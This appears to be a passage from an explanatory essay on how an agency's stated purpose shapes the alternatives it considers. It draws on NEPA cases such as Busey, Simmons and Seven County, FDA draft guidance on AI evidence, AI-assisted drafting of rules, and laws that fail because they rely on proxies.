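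The carmakers' side offered reasons in court for rejecting an airbags-only rule, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The justices refused to consider them because NHTSA had not given them when it made its decision. An agency that relied on a language model's answer would have the same problem if its lawyers worked out a justification later. The judge in the humanities grants case did not decide the claims under this statute, so her ruling does not show how the test would apply to a prompt.

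### How the stated purpose determines the options

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, is more explicit. Before a federal agency carries out, funds or permits a project that may significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement that covers the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency may still choose the more harmful option. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the act applies to over 100,000 federal actions a year, though only those with significant effects need a full statement.

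An agency preparing a statement has to decide, in order, what the project is for, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how closely to study each one. The first decision limits the other two. In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, illustrated this with an imaginary nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If the purpose is to supply New England with energy, a reactor in northern New York might do just as well. If the purpose is also to create jobs in Vernon, the same New York reactor is a much worse alternative.

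An agency or developer that already knows which option it wants can therefore write a purpose that only that option satisfies. The fire station planner could likewise defend the list of five plots by declaring that the purpose was to find a use for council land.

*Busey* concerned a plan by the port authority in Toledo, Ohio, to build an airport hub for Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline then based in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Burlington had looked at 17 sites in four states before choosing Toledo. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the plan, briefly described five alternatives but studied only two in depth: approving the plan and doing nothing. The agency had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo to benefit the city's economy. Fort Wayne could not meet that goal, however good its airport. The FAA ruled out other layouts and other Toledo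 airports because of cost and technical problems.

Local residents argued that the real goal was a hub for Burlington, and that Fort Wayne would serve it at least as well. The court sided with the FAA because Congress had left the location of hubs to the market, and because a hub in Indiana would have done nothing for Toledo, which had lost more than 7,000 jobs. But the court also said that an agency may not define its purpose so narrowly that only one option can meet it and the review becomes "a foreordained formality", or so broadly that the number of alternatives becomes infinite.

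The 1991 decision seemed hard to reconcile with existing law on alternatives. Kirsch and Rippy (1991) proposed an interpretation that would make it consistent with earlier cases and the federal regulations.

### A reservoir for two customers

The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). Marion, a city in southern Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek to create a lake that would supply both the city and a neighbouring water district with 15,000 rural customers. The lake would have flooded about one and a half square miles of wetlands, woods and farms. The dam needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which defined the project's purpose as supplying the city and the district from a single source, and compared the dam only with other single sources.

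This excluded every combination of two smaller sources, including combinations that might have cost less or flooded less land. Marion could perhaps have connected its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake, seven miles away, while the proposed reservoir was twelve miles away. The Corps had never studied whether the city and the district needed to share a source. The court accepted that a single source might well be best, but said the Corps could not know this until it tested the assumption. It ordered the permit cancelled.

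The two courts disagree about whose goal counts. The Seventh Circuit held that an agency must consider ways to achieve the general goal, which in Marion's case was more water, and must be sceptical of how the applicant describes that goal. The D.C. Circuit had already criticized this approach because somebody has to decide which goal is the general one. The objection is fair, because Marion's purpose could have been a dam, a single source, more water, or simply enough water, and the last would make conservation an alternative.

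The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. A hub in Fort Wayne would not have helped Toledo, whereas water from Rend Lake could have met Marion's need. One test that separates the cases fairly well is whether an excluded option would give applicants what they ultimately need. But that test gives no weight to people with other needs, such as the campers near Toledo whose campground the FAA planned to move because of aircraft noise.

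Once the purpose is broad enough, an agency could generate alternatives systematically, for example by searching for designs that cost slightly more than the cheapest one. With a purpose as narrow as Marion's, that search would have produced more single-reservoir designs.

### Less scrutiny since 2023

Federal regulations had required agencies to examine "all reasonable alternatives". In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to call for "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are "technically and economically feasible, and meet the purpose and need of the proposal". According to a law-firm analysis co-written by Spies, these changes largely codify existing rules and case law. But the act itself now ties alternatives to the proposal's purpose, so a challenge to a missing alternative will often have to start with the purpose.

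The amendments also generally cap an impact statement at 150 to 300 pages and give the agency two years to finish it. In 2025 the White House council that had issued the government-wide regulations withdrew them all, leaving each agency to write its own procedures.

The Supreme Court then told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved it had written more than 3,600 pages of environmental analysis but had not examined in detail the effects of extra drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court found this inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the board could leave out the effects of separate projects.

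That dispute was about effects, but the ruling also covers "feasible alternatives". The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) quotes the Court's instruction that judges defer to an agency's choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A purpose as narrow as Marion's will probably be harder to challenge now, but a challenge may still succeed. The *Simmons* court also deferred to the agency on such choices and still found that this one had gone too far.

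Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Railways have to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring them, so the board could not have rejected the line for carrying oil, and a study of drilling and refining could not have changed its decision. This seems a better principle than general deference for deciding what a review may omit, because it depends on whether the missing information could affect the decision. It would not have excused NHTSA, which was free to require airbags.

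### The FDA's "question of interest"

These duties apply to government agencies. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model will address.
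2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and how the company will use its output.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

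In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants to know which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If an AI model alone makes that choice, a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high and the company needs stronger evidence that the model is adequate. If the model isn't adequate, the company can add other kinds of evidence, improve the model, or change what it uses the model for.

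The first two steps require companies to write down things that developers often leave unstated. The FDA's guidance does not cover the American care-management software, but the same exercise would have helped there. The developers would have written "which patients need the most care?" as the question and "predicted cost" as the model's output, and a reader could have asked whether the two matched. The label audit starts with a similar comparison.

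The seven steps do not include checking whether the company has chosen the right question. Suppose the reaction sometimes occurs three days after the dose, but the company asks only who is safe for the first 24 hours. A model could answer that question accurately, and the company could complete every step, while patients who fall ill on the third day go unprotected. The guidance encourages companies to consult the FDA early, and a doctor there might notice the problem. But that would depend on the doctor's knowledge, because the framework tests a model against the question the company wrote. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, is also only advice, and companies may use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

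### Rules drafted with a language model

Governments have also begun to use AI to help write their own rules. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a US plan to speed up deregulation by using Google's Gemini model to draft supporting text for new rules. The plan became public through a lawyer at the Department of Transportation, whose safety agency lost the airbag case. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that judges can strike down a rule as arbitrary and capricious if an agency does not fully follow the required procedures.

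The article gives no example of an AI-drafted rule that left out an important alternative. The plan still matters because judges look in the supporting text for signs that an agency considered its options. In 1981 the absence of any sentence about airbags was good evidence that NHTSA had not thought about requiring them. A language model can in seconds write a plausible paragraph rejecting an airbags-only rule, whether or not any official has considered one, and that paragraph would make the omission harder for a court to detect. A record of the prompts and drafts, with the name of the official who weighed each alternative, would be better evidence than the finished text.

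The same tools could also help if an official asked several models for objections and alternatives before settling on a draft, although the models may miss the same ones.

Officials may not allow much time for checking the output. The British government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses about water regulation into themes. According to the government, this took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can have read only a fraction of them carefully. They could have found mislabelled responses by checking a sample, but an objection that only a few people raised might not have appeared in that sample.

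### When the legal rule is the faulty proxy

Laws can have specification gaps too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that lawmakers, like AI developers, often write rules in terms of a proxy because their real purpose is hard to define. The rule fails when the proxy does not match the purpose. It can be underinclusive, missing conduct it should cover, or overinclusive, covering conduct it should not.

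The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is an example of an underinclusive rule. It bans countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. By the usual interpretation, the missile was never in orbit, so the treaty did not cover it. A 1979 agreement banned such missiles by name.

New technology can open a gap in a law without anyone looking for a loophole. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Lawmakers expected people to buy digital tape recorders, and their definition of a digital musical recording left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act did not apply because the device copied music from hard drives.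 The judges recognized that this would make the act largely useless, but they followed its wording.

Anti-hacking law has the opposite fault of covering too much. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it could criminalize sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work against company policy. Courts eventually narrowed it, but only after prosecutors had charged people for violating a website's terms of service.

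A crude proxy can still be the right choice. "Speed Limit 55" bans some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating the purpose in the text of the law. Stating the purpose has limits. A Senate report had explained the aim of the recording act, but the court still followed the definition. The environmental cases also show that a stated purpose can itself be too narrow.

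The page limit for impact statements is another proxy, meant to encourage a focused review. An agency can meet the limit by cutting repetition or by dropping an alternative from the analysis, and a reader can't tell which from the page count.

AI may help find drafting mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a flaw in gambling legislation. Stokel-Walker reports that the flaw let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Such a tool probably works best where the law's purpose is obvious, as with a tax meant to raise money.

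### What the duties cost and what they catch

Critics of environmental review blame lawsuits for much of the delay. The GW Regulatory Studies Center writes that litigation has expanded the scope of reviews and made them longer and more expensive. The Utah railway supports this. The board approved the line in December 2021, and extracts published by Rieders Travis show that construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. If the three concurring justices were right that the board could not have rejected the line over the freight it would carry, the delay could not have led to a better decision.

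The Marion dispute took even longer. Eight years after the city proposed its reservoir, it still had no new water supply. Much of that delay came from failing to examine the alternatives. A judge had told the Corps in the first lawsuit that nobody had justified the single-source assumption, but the Corps kept it through a full impact statement, a public hearing and more than a thousand written comments. Comparing one large source with two smaller ones at the start would have taken less work. Kranz and Perls (2025) similarly warn that if agencies shorten their reviews too much after *Seven County*, especially by cutting public comment, opponents may sue more and projects may take longer.

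The benefits can far outweigh the burden. In 1980 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints would save about 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. Not all of those lives can be attributed to the airbag ruling, since the department might have changed its mind anyway, but the burden of reconsidering one option was tiny compared with the number of lives at stake.

Famous lawsuits are a poor sample for judging the duties overall. They don't include agencies that found a better option early because they expected a challenge, or developers who gave up on a good project because the review was too expensive. The cases do suggest that scrutiny is most worthwhile when somebody can name a realistic option that the agency has not studied and has the power to choose.

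These cases also depended on outsiders. Insurance companies challenged the repeal of the passive-restraint rule, and landowners who stood to lose from the dam proposed the Rend Lake pipeline. Courts do not search for alternatives themselves. In *Simmons* the judges wrote that they did not know what other options existed, because the Corps had not looked.
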